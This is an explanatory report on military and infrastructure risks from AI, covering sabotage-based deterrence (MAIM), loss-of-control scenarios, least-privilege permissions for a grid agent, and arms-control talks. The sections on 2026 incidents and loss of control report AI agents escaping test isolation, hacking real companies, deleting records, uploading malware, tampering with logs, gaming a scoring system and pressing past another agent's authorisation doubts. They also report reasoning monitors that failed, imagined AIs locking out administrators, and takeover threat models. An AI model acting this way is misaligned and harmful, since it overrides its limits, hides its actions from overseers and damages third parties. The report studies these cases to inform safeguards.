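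Hospitals and drinking water have extra protection. The protocol prohibits attacks that destroy waterworks or make them useless in order to deprive civilians of water, so bombing a data centre to stop a city's pumps would probably be illegal even if an army also used the data centre. If the pumps fail as a side effect, the attack's legality depends mainly on proportionality. A hospital's special protection probably doesn't extend to a data centre where the hospital rents space.

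Generous and colleagues leave open whether AI companies and scientists would be legal targets in a war, but existing rules partly answer the question. A company's employees are civilians, whom an enemy may not attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting. A programmer who improves a general-purpose model almost certainly doesn't, while one who helps a headquarters pick targets during a battle might. Even when the employees may not be attacked, the building where they work can be a lawful target, though the attacker must count them among the expected civilian casualties.

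### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state might also attack because it fears what a rival's AI will become. The best-known version of this argument comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. (The US government's official term "super intelligence", adopted in September 2026, covers AI in general.)

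Their argument starts with what they call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, it would squeeze a decade of AI development into a year. A country a few months ahead could then gain an enormous lead, and might use it to develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

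Rivals would be in danger whether the project succeeded or failed. If the leading country kept control of its AI, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, the AI could threaten everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it finishes. They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read the developers' messages and hack their phones to learn what the project is doing.
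2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or coerced insiders corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints. Training often goes wrong for innocent reasons, which makes this hard to notice.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Attackers disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. **Physical strikes.** Missiles or drones hit the data centre or its power plant.
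5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker strikes many data centres, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If every major power knows that its rivals can attack its AI systems, none should start a bid for dominance, because none can expect to complete it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes relations between the leading powers, and they say they are analysing such attacks, not advocating them. They also think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

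The standoff would have to be maintained. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss the escalation ladder openly, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They recommend building large data centres far from cities and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

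Building data centres far from cities would protect residents from a stray missile, but not from every type of attack on the escalation ladder. From the third step up, the targets include power plants, and a plant that supplies a data centre may also supply a town. Covert sabotage has a different weakness as a deterrent, because a government that thinks its training run failed through bad luck will try again.

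### Would the threat work?

In nuclear deterrence, a missile launch is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no equivalent trigger for an attack. If AI does 60% of a laboratory's research this month and 70% the next, a rival state can always conclude that the threshold for attacking is still some way off. It may also misjudge how capable the AI is, or miss a project in a hidden data centre.

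Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can work without exact red lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and they note that no enemy has brought the grid down. This is weak evidence, since an enemy might have had other reasons not to try.

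They also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to react, but one critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. If spies need two months to confirm what a rival is doing and leaders need another month to agree on an attack, a recursion that takes a year leaves nine months to carry out the attack, but one that takes six weeks is over before the spies have finished. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a 2023 proposal to enforce a ban on advanced AI, if necessary by bombing rogue data centres, also depends on a warning sign that comes early enough to act on.

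Another objection is that the threat gives a determined country little reason to stop. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that a government loses its project either way, whether it gives in or suffers the attack. Let success be worth 100 to the government and stopping be worth 0. If a successful attack only ends the project, even a small chance of escaping one makes racing worthwhile. If the attack also does 50 worth of other damage, racing pays when

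(1 − p) × 100 > p × 50,

where p is the chance that the rival stops the project. That means racing pays whenever p is below about 67%. So a threat has to be both painful and likely to succeed, but a more painful attack also gives the victim more reason to hit back. (These values are invented, and they leave out what the project costs.)

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even if it didn't stop the race. A government that kept racing would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions.

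Spreading AI training across many smaller sites would make an attack less likely to succeed, and Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to learn how to do this. A country can also rebuild what it loses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips reduce the computing that a given model needs. If that amount halved every year, a project that needed 320,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in five years, and a building for 10,000 chips is much easier to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, for now, the leading projects need data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground, out of reach of conventional strikes. They see mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a way to gain some years for agreements that states can verify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also conclude that sabotage could slow AI but not stop it permanently.

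They also worry that data centres could become too secure to sabotage covertly. AI could help developers fix security flaws in their software and catch infiltrators. A rival that could no longer hack or infiltrate a project would have to choose between accepting it and attacking it with missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because states would attack to stop a project, not to punish an earlier strike. But Wildeford and Delaney also argue that the victim might retaliate, and that fear of this could deter the saboteur. American policy already allows for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, so China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than a nuclear war.

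Hendrycks and Khoja think a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, so they expect governments eventually to accept sabotage as self-defence. Current law doesn't support that view. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, and most governments reject force against a danger that may be years away. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it. Training a model is further from an armed attack than building a reactor that could produce material for bombs. States may break the law if they think their survival is at stake, but an attacker could expect little sympathy from other governments.

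### Does racing make a preventive war more likely?

A country starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Generous and colleagues fear that an "AI gap" of only several months could bring a large military advantage and provoke strikes on AI infrastructure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race increases the danger by leaving less time to calm crises or negotiate. They use game theory to compare the usual case for racing with their own view.

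| Result for one country | Case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the right-hand column, it gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, because AGI may not bring dominance and haste makes disasters more likely. Racing still looks better if the rival races, so the better choice depends largely on whether the rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that starts racing may persuade its rival to do the same.

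Fear of losing such a race isn't enough to start a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that an adversary of the United States may doubt that AI can bring decisive power, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. If the adversary puts the chances of these at 50%, 40% and 25%, the chance of all three is 5%. If it also considers nuclear war just as bad as being conquered, and an attack on American data centres has a 10% chance of leading to one, attacking would be foolish even if it was certain to stop the project. If the three estimates rise to 80%, 80% and 50%, the combined chance is 32%, and an attack looks worthwhile if it has at least about a one-in-three chance of success.

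Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States try to lower the last estimate by showing restraint. In the example, reducing it from 50% to 10% lowers the danger to about 6%, which makes attacking foolish again. But a government planning to dominate others would make the same promises, and a later president could break promises that were sincere.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They think a country would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. MAIM mostly concerns attacks on the country leading the race, but on this view the countries behind it may be in more danger.

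History also gives some reason to doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did. The countries whose nuclear programmes have been bombed (Iraq, Syria and Iran) had no nuclear weapons. A smaller country with a promising AI project and no nuclear weapons would have less protection than China or the United States.

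Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would justify a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he warns that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry more resilient.

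Hendrycks and colleagues advise leaving data centres exposed, because they fear that a country with protected ones could race ahead in AI without being stopped. Mazarr takes the opposite view, reasoning that an attack is less tempting if it probably won't work. The Gulf strikes make the agreement Hendrycks and colleagues propose harder to keep, because companies now have an ordinary reason to protect their buildings. A rival that saw concrete going up around a data centre couldn't easily tell whether the owner was worried about drones or preparing to race.

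## What if the AI acts against the people who run it?

AI models broke into real companies' computers several times in 2026 while trying to finish tasks in a test. They did not appear to be seeking control, and they are not known to have damaged any infrastructure. The harm such behaviour could do outside a test depends heavily on what machinery an AI can operate and how many people it needs to keep that machinery running.

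*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that failures become more dangerous as AI is built into essential services. It may be hard to say when control was lost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts a gradual process, and the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment".

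### How many helpers would it need?

An AI with no access to machinery must rely on people for any physical action. It might persuade, pay or deceive them, but each helper could refuse or call the police. An AI that operates breakers, pumps or drones can do harm without helpers. If it also ran power stations and repair robots, it could keep operating after people tried to stop it.

An AI can cause harm much more easily than it can sustain it. Suppose an AI opens the breakers at 300 substations. The utility disconnects the AI and sends out 30 crews. Each crew can restore four substations a day by hand, so the work takes two and a half days. It would take far longer if the AI had ruined large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, or if it still controlled the telephone network the crews relied on. But a long blackout could cut power to the AI's own computers.

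An AI's dependence on human maintenance is the main reason to doubt that it could hold out against people for long. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND argue that an AI would need four things to threaten human extinction: the aim of causing it, control of key physical systems, the ability to get human help without being found out, and the ability to survive without human maintenance. The last looks especially difficult, because cooling pumps wear out, chips fail, and people make and deliver the spare parts.

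Incompatible equipment is another obstacle. Neighbouring substations may have relays from different makers and decades, and some machines have no network connection at all. An AI that learned to control one site might have to start again at the next. But a central coordinator removes much of this protection, because its owners have already connected the different machines to it.

An AI's dependence on people may also protect us less than it seems to. Workers who keep a power station running so that their town has heat also keep the local data centre running, whatever they think of the AI it runs.

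### Three imagined disasters

In 2025, Boudreaux and Nidhi Kalra, also of RAND, published several scenarios of AI going wrong. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quote three of them in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and estimate what each would cost.

In the first, American utilities hand much of the grid to AI systems that turn out to have the wrong goal. The AIs black out customers to balance supply and demand. People buy batteries, which increases demand, so the AIs restrict battery production. They also target military bases as inefficient users. By 2028 some of the AIs block human intervention entirely, and China accuses the United States of unleashing destabilising AI and threatens to intervene.

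To price this, Stix and colleagues assume that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months. At the low end that is about 82 million megawatt-hours. Each megawatt-hour that customers don't receive costs the economy at least $10,000, so the loss is

82 million × $10,000 ≈ $0.8 trillion.

The high end, with more missing electricity and a higher cost for each unit, is $3.7 trillion.

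In the military scenario, an AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones that jam signals. China responds quickly, and both sides mobilise AI-directed systems that interpret threats in incompatible ways. Neighbouring countries deploy automated defences with little supervision, and skirmishes become common. The estimated cost, based on studies of a conflict over Taiwan, is $1 trillion to $10 trillion, excluding the fighting. Kalra and Boudreaux set the first incident in late 2025, but no clash of this kind is publicly known to have happened then.

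In the last scenario, a cybersecurity AI treats slow humans as a risk and locks administrators out. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. Engineers take systems offline, but the AI is hard to remove because it is embedded in firmware and backups. The estimated cost ranges from $1.3 trillion to $25 trillion. For the upper figure, Stix and colleagues assume that the whole United States suffers as badly as Puerto Rico did from Hurricane Maria in 2017, which seems extreme.

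These figures measure how bad the disasters would be, not how likely they are. Each of the three AIs pursues a goal that people gave it and treats those people as an obstacle, rather than wanting power for its own sake. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a good objection to stories like this: an AI has to perform well on lesser decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and a system that took its goals so literally would fail on the lesser ones. A grid AI that balanced supply by blacking out villages would probably do so in its first small trial. The objection is weaker for faults that appear only in conditions missing from the trial, like the one that overheated the transformer in the earlier example.

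Stix and colleagues also sort events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" is easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion. Their example is a coding AI that deleted a company's database against instructions. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually end it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

They reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to evaluate. Eight, including the three above, were bounded, and four were strict. One of the strict scenarios is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In one of its endings, AI kills most people with biological weapons and hunts down survivors with drones.

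Stix and colleagues' classification uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so it can't distinguish one night of severe damage from a smaller problem that nobody can stop. This flaw matters for infrastructure because grid operators would respond to the two very differently.

### Permissions for a grid agent

Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI escape control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on things that the AI's owner can decide:

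- **Deployment context** is where the AI works and what it does there. A model that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps select the army's targets.
- **Affordances** are the means it has of affecting the world, such as an internet connection or a link to a breaker.
- **Permissions** are what it may do with those means.

Suppose a utility wants an AI agent to balance supply and demand using 500 megawatts of batteries. The context is clearly high-stakes, because a failure could spread quickly to hospitals and military bases. The utility should then ask whether the agent needs each connection and give it the least authority that will do the job. The result might look like this:

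| Connection | Does the agent need it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Substation readings | Yes | Read only |
| Weather forecasts | Yes | Receive files, with no open internet access |
| Batteries | Yes | Charge or discharge at up to 100 megawatts |
| Circuit breakers | Occasionally | Propose a change for an operator to approve |
| Protection relay settings | No | None |
| Staff accounts and activity logs | No | None |

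The battery limit provides most of the protection. Without it, the agent could switch from charging at 500 megawatts to discharging at 500, a swing of 1,000 megawatts. That could cause a blackout if the grid keeps 300 megawatts in reserve. With the limit, the largest swing is 200 megawatts, which the reserve can cover whether the agent is faulty, hostile or controlled by a hacker. Separate hardware has to enforce the limit because the agent might be able to change a limit in its own software.

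If ten utilities on the same grid use the same model and it fails at all of them at once, the swing is 2,000 megawatts, even though each utility's limit looks safe on its own. Stix and colleagues therefore advise owners to look for failures that cascade between systems.

Tight permissions also make an agent less useful. During a sudden shortage, the utility might badly need the other 400 megawatts, and after two quiet years a manager could reasonably propose raising the limit. Stix and colleagues expect economic and military competition to loosen such restrictions over time. A sufficiently capable AI might also persuade its operators to loosen them. Stix and colleagues still set some absolute limits, and would reject direct AI control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits.

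Some people conclude that once AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a disaster, loss of control will very probably follow, because nobody can prove that a system will never malfunction. That conclusion is too strong, because the outcome depends on whether safeguards improve faster than AI gains ability and access. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is about 40%. If the risk starts at 1% and better safeguards halve it each year, the total chance never exceeds 2%.

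### The break-ins of 2026

Permissions work only if the AI can't get around them. In several tests of hacking ability in 2026, models did.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems. The instructions for each test said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records.

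Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer clues, but the model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. They concluded that it had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. They found no sign that it had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide.

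This was Anthropic's judgement of its own products, and it had changed since July, when the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The research organisation METR has since agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, though in that case the testers had deliberately given it access.

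In a more elaborate incident in July, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to the agents trying to cheat on a hacking test by finding the answers. They shared what they found on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved.

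Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. This was the closest any of these cases came to seeking power, though OpenAI describes it as growing out of the effort to pass the test. One agent paused because it doubted it was authorised to attack a real company, and another then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on six days of work at OpenAI. In a short summary, Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and that they tried to tamper with logs while working out how to fool the test's scoring system. Anthropic's finding that its models concealed nothing therefore doesn't hold for AI agents in general.

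Other companies had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real systems.

These tests were unusual because the developers had told the models to hack something and had removed many of the usual safeguards. A grid agent would instead have instructions to keep the power on. None of the accounts describes damage to a power grid, factory or weapon, or a plan to take control from people. But they do show that capable models may pursue a task well past its intended limits, and that telling a model it has no access is no substitute for removing the access. A utility should check that its agent cannot reach the relay settings.

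These cases also show that supervision can be hard. Some OpenAI staff noticed message-board activity in late May, but nobody connected it to the wider problem until July. At Anthropic, new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Monitors that blocked dangerous actions did better. This suggests that on a grid, it is better to check the commands an agent sends than to rely on its explanations.

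CNAS (2026) calls AI that deceives its users a new kind of insider threat, and points out that even a failure without deception can lead an army to stop using a weapon. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the US military lost so much trust in the system that it effectively took Patriot offline.

### Christiano's three years

According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He reasons that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. A model that behaves well because good behaviour scores well may stop once it can achieve its goal another way.

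The OpenAI incident fits the first part of this argument well, because the agents were trying to trick a scoring system. It supports the second part less well, because cheating on a test requires persistence, but a takeover also requires aims that extend beyond the test and a way to hold on to power afterwards.

Robots probably couldn't provide that by 2029. China, by far the largest producer, made about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025. If its output doubled every year, it would have made about 400,000 in total by the end of 2029, which is fewer than the number of people who work for American utilities. An AI that took over on Christiano's timetable would therefore still need many people to work for it, whether they chose to, were deceived or were threatened.

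Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy and calls the idea that AI could develop its successors without people "a big if". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that technologists use speculative "existential" risks and the supposed race with China to justify abandoning the strict safety thresholds of the nuclear age. On this view, fear of a future AI is already making it easier to deploy unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure.

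This is a serious criticism of how some people use the warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is wrong. Both concerns call for many of the same precautions on a power grid, such as strict testing, narrow permissions and equipment that works without the AI. Officials may reach similar conclusions when they practise for a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises about a "robot insurgency" in which participants gave priority to faster analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan made before the crisis.

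### Obedient machines and coups

AI that does exactly what it is told creates a different danger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power, because it would need fewer soldiers and officials to cooperate. They worry about AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that a developer builds in, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful models.

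Coups have failed because people refused orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. If a plot needs 50 commanders and each has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If automation reduces the number to five, that chance rises to 59%. Real coups don't need every commander to obey, and officers watch what others do before they choose a side, but relying on fewer people still leaves fewer chances for someone to refuse.

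If an AI acts against the people who run it, control of infrastructure matters as much as control of weapons. When rebel troops took Berlin in March 1920, a general strike cut off the city's electricity, water and trains, and the rebels gave up within a week. If AI had been running the power stations, the strike would have cut off much less.

Human conscience, however, is an unreliable safeguard. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. Automation could also prevent some coups, because a colonel who can persuade soldiers to join him may be unable to command drones that accept only orders verified by the legal chain of command. Such drones would help protect a government from its army, but would give the public less protection from the government.

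Today's armed forces are also far from this point. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will have human officers, and its drones will need people to fuel, arm and repair them. A group that captured a capital with machines would still have to collect taxes and keep shops supplied. Those obstacles will shrink if companies and governments automate the economy as they hope to.

Developers could train military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders, such as firing on a parliament. But such an AI may also wrongly refuse a legal order, perhaps during a battle. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic counted its model's reported refusals against the company, so suppliers that want military contracts now have a reason to make their models more obedient.

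## What limits on military AI have been agreed or proposed, and could they be checked?

No binding treaty deals specifically with military AI. The United States and China have both said that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and most other countries want rules on autonomous weapons. Outsiders would find such limits hard to check because they depend on whether a person or a machine made a decision inside a command post, which satellite images can't show.

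### What Washington and Beijing have said

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes the year of "grinding diplomacy" it took to reach this one agreement.

*AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, points out that the promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A country could keep the promise while letting AI merge its satellite and radar warnings, rate an alarm as 99% certain, pick the targets and draft the order, as long as the president made the final decision.

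In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a set of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) call a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic". They would rather divide nuclear operations into steps and look for red lines that China and the United States could both accept. That could be more useful than a single rule, since AI that recognises sunlit clouds is much less dangerous than AI that picks targets. But each side would have to tell the other something about how its nuclear command works, and Xiao and colleagues don't expect such openness soon. They also suggest asking Britain, France and Russia to make the same promise, though Britain and France already made a similar one with the United States in 2022.

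American and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue. After another summit that September, Axios reported that the United States had announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

An incident channel could help in the first section's scenario, where Country B's officers see dead screens and can't tell an accident from an attack, but only if officials answer it. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites doubts from Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University. Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and Freeman thinks they may need days to agree on a response in any crisis. That may be too slow for automated network defences, since two of them could exchange ten replies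 in under two minutes.

The government making the call may also be unable to say why its system misbehaved or promise that it won't happen again. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that AI failures often resist simple explanation. The government could still say that it didn't order the attack and has switched the system off, which the other side could partly check by watching whether the attack stopped.

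Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, and accounts of what they agreed differ. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (The administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) In the same interview he described a weaker rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

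China's account was more general. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes the point about military decisions.

The differences would matter in a war. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. If a person has to take part in every military decision that AI makes, a campaign like that needs at least 13,000 human decisions, and a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles breaks the rule every time it fires. If a person only has to launch each major operation, one decision could cover the whole campaign. An operator who never approves anything but can switch the system off might satisfy the Chinese wording. The Shenzhen understanding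 may help officials negotiate something firmer, but so far neither country could convincingly accuse the other of breaking it.

### Red lines for cyber agents

*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Brookings Institution in September 2026, contains more specific proposals. It presents an American view by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese view by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both experts took part in an unofficial dialogue on AI that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

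The Straits Times reports that Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

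Jiang proposes that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The definition matters because the dialogue's two teams use some terms differently, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that they keep separate glossaries for that reason. Suppose the United States counts a system as under human control if an officer can stop it, while China does so if an officer approved its mission that morning. Both could report full compliance while running systems that the other would call autonomous.

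Cyberattacks are a sensible first subject for limits. Just Security, an online law and policy forum, notes that decades of cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators kept them carefully limited. The AI agents that broke into real companies in 2026 exceeded their limits. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense (2025) that automated attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) should top the agenda when nuclear states talk.

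Sisson's rule still allows a person to order such an attack. If a general in Country A tells an AI to blind Country B's warning radar, A has followed the rule, but B loses its radar just as it would if the AI had chosen the target itself. An agent may also attack targets that nobody foresaw. Suppose an officer orders an attack on a port's computers, and the agent shuts down the substation because that is the easiest method. If the substation also powers the radar, the agent has disabled a warning system that no human chose to attack. To prevent this, the rule would have to require human approval for each target, and armed forces would lose some of the speed that attracted them to agents.

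Private ownership poses a further problem, because governments would be making promises about networks they only partly own. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang calls for research into how weaknesses in private companies' systems could spread to nuclear facilities, and for laws to regulate such companies.

Neither China nor the United States has endorsed the proposals. China's foreign ministry has a department that handles both AI and nuclear arms control, so its negotiators know who is responsible for the issue. In the United States, the White House, State Department, Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility.

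### Who votes for rules

The UN General Assembly can't bind its members, but its votes show which countries oppose which proposals. The 2023 and 2024 results below are from its disarmament committee, and those for 2025 are from the full Assembly.

| Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 | 5: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | 8, including China and Israel |
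| Military AI, 2024 | 165 | 2: North Korea, Russia | 6, including Iran and Saudi Arabia |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 5, including Iran and Saudi Arabia |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9: Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | 44 |

According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, India and Russia opposed a text that mainly asked for countries' views. The American position on military AI hardened between 2024 and 2025. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* does not list the United States among the countries that opposed the 2024 text or abstained. In 2025, the United States joined Russia and North Korea in voting against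 a text that mostly arranged informal discussions in Geneva.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) quotes a demand that countries maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, including three that had already promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. One likely reason is that the demand covers all of these systems, not only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that already uses software to merge warning data may not want to publicly debate how much oversight that software gets. India, which did not vote against the text, took a narrower position in October 2026. Its delegate said that humans should take "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to News India Times' *India Pushes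 For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

Countries hold talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva under a 1980 convention that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before a review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one country can block them.

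The compromise, reached early on 21 November, gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the compromise a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The committee wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

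Those states could write a treaty without the others, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. It would take effect sooner and might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it wouldn't bind the countries that stayed out, including some with the most advanced militaries.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out much of what the earlier sections describe. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) uses much the same definition as the American one for "out of the loop" weapons. That definition excludes the Maven Smart System as long as an officer approves each strike, however quickly. A cyber agent that opens an enemy's circuit breakers would also be a poor fit for a convention on conventional weapons.

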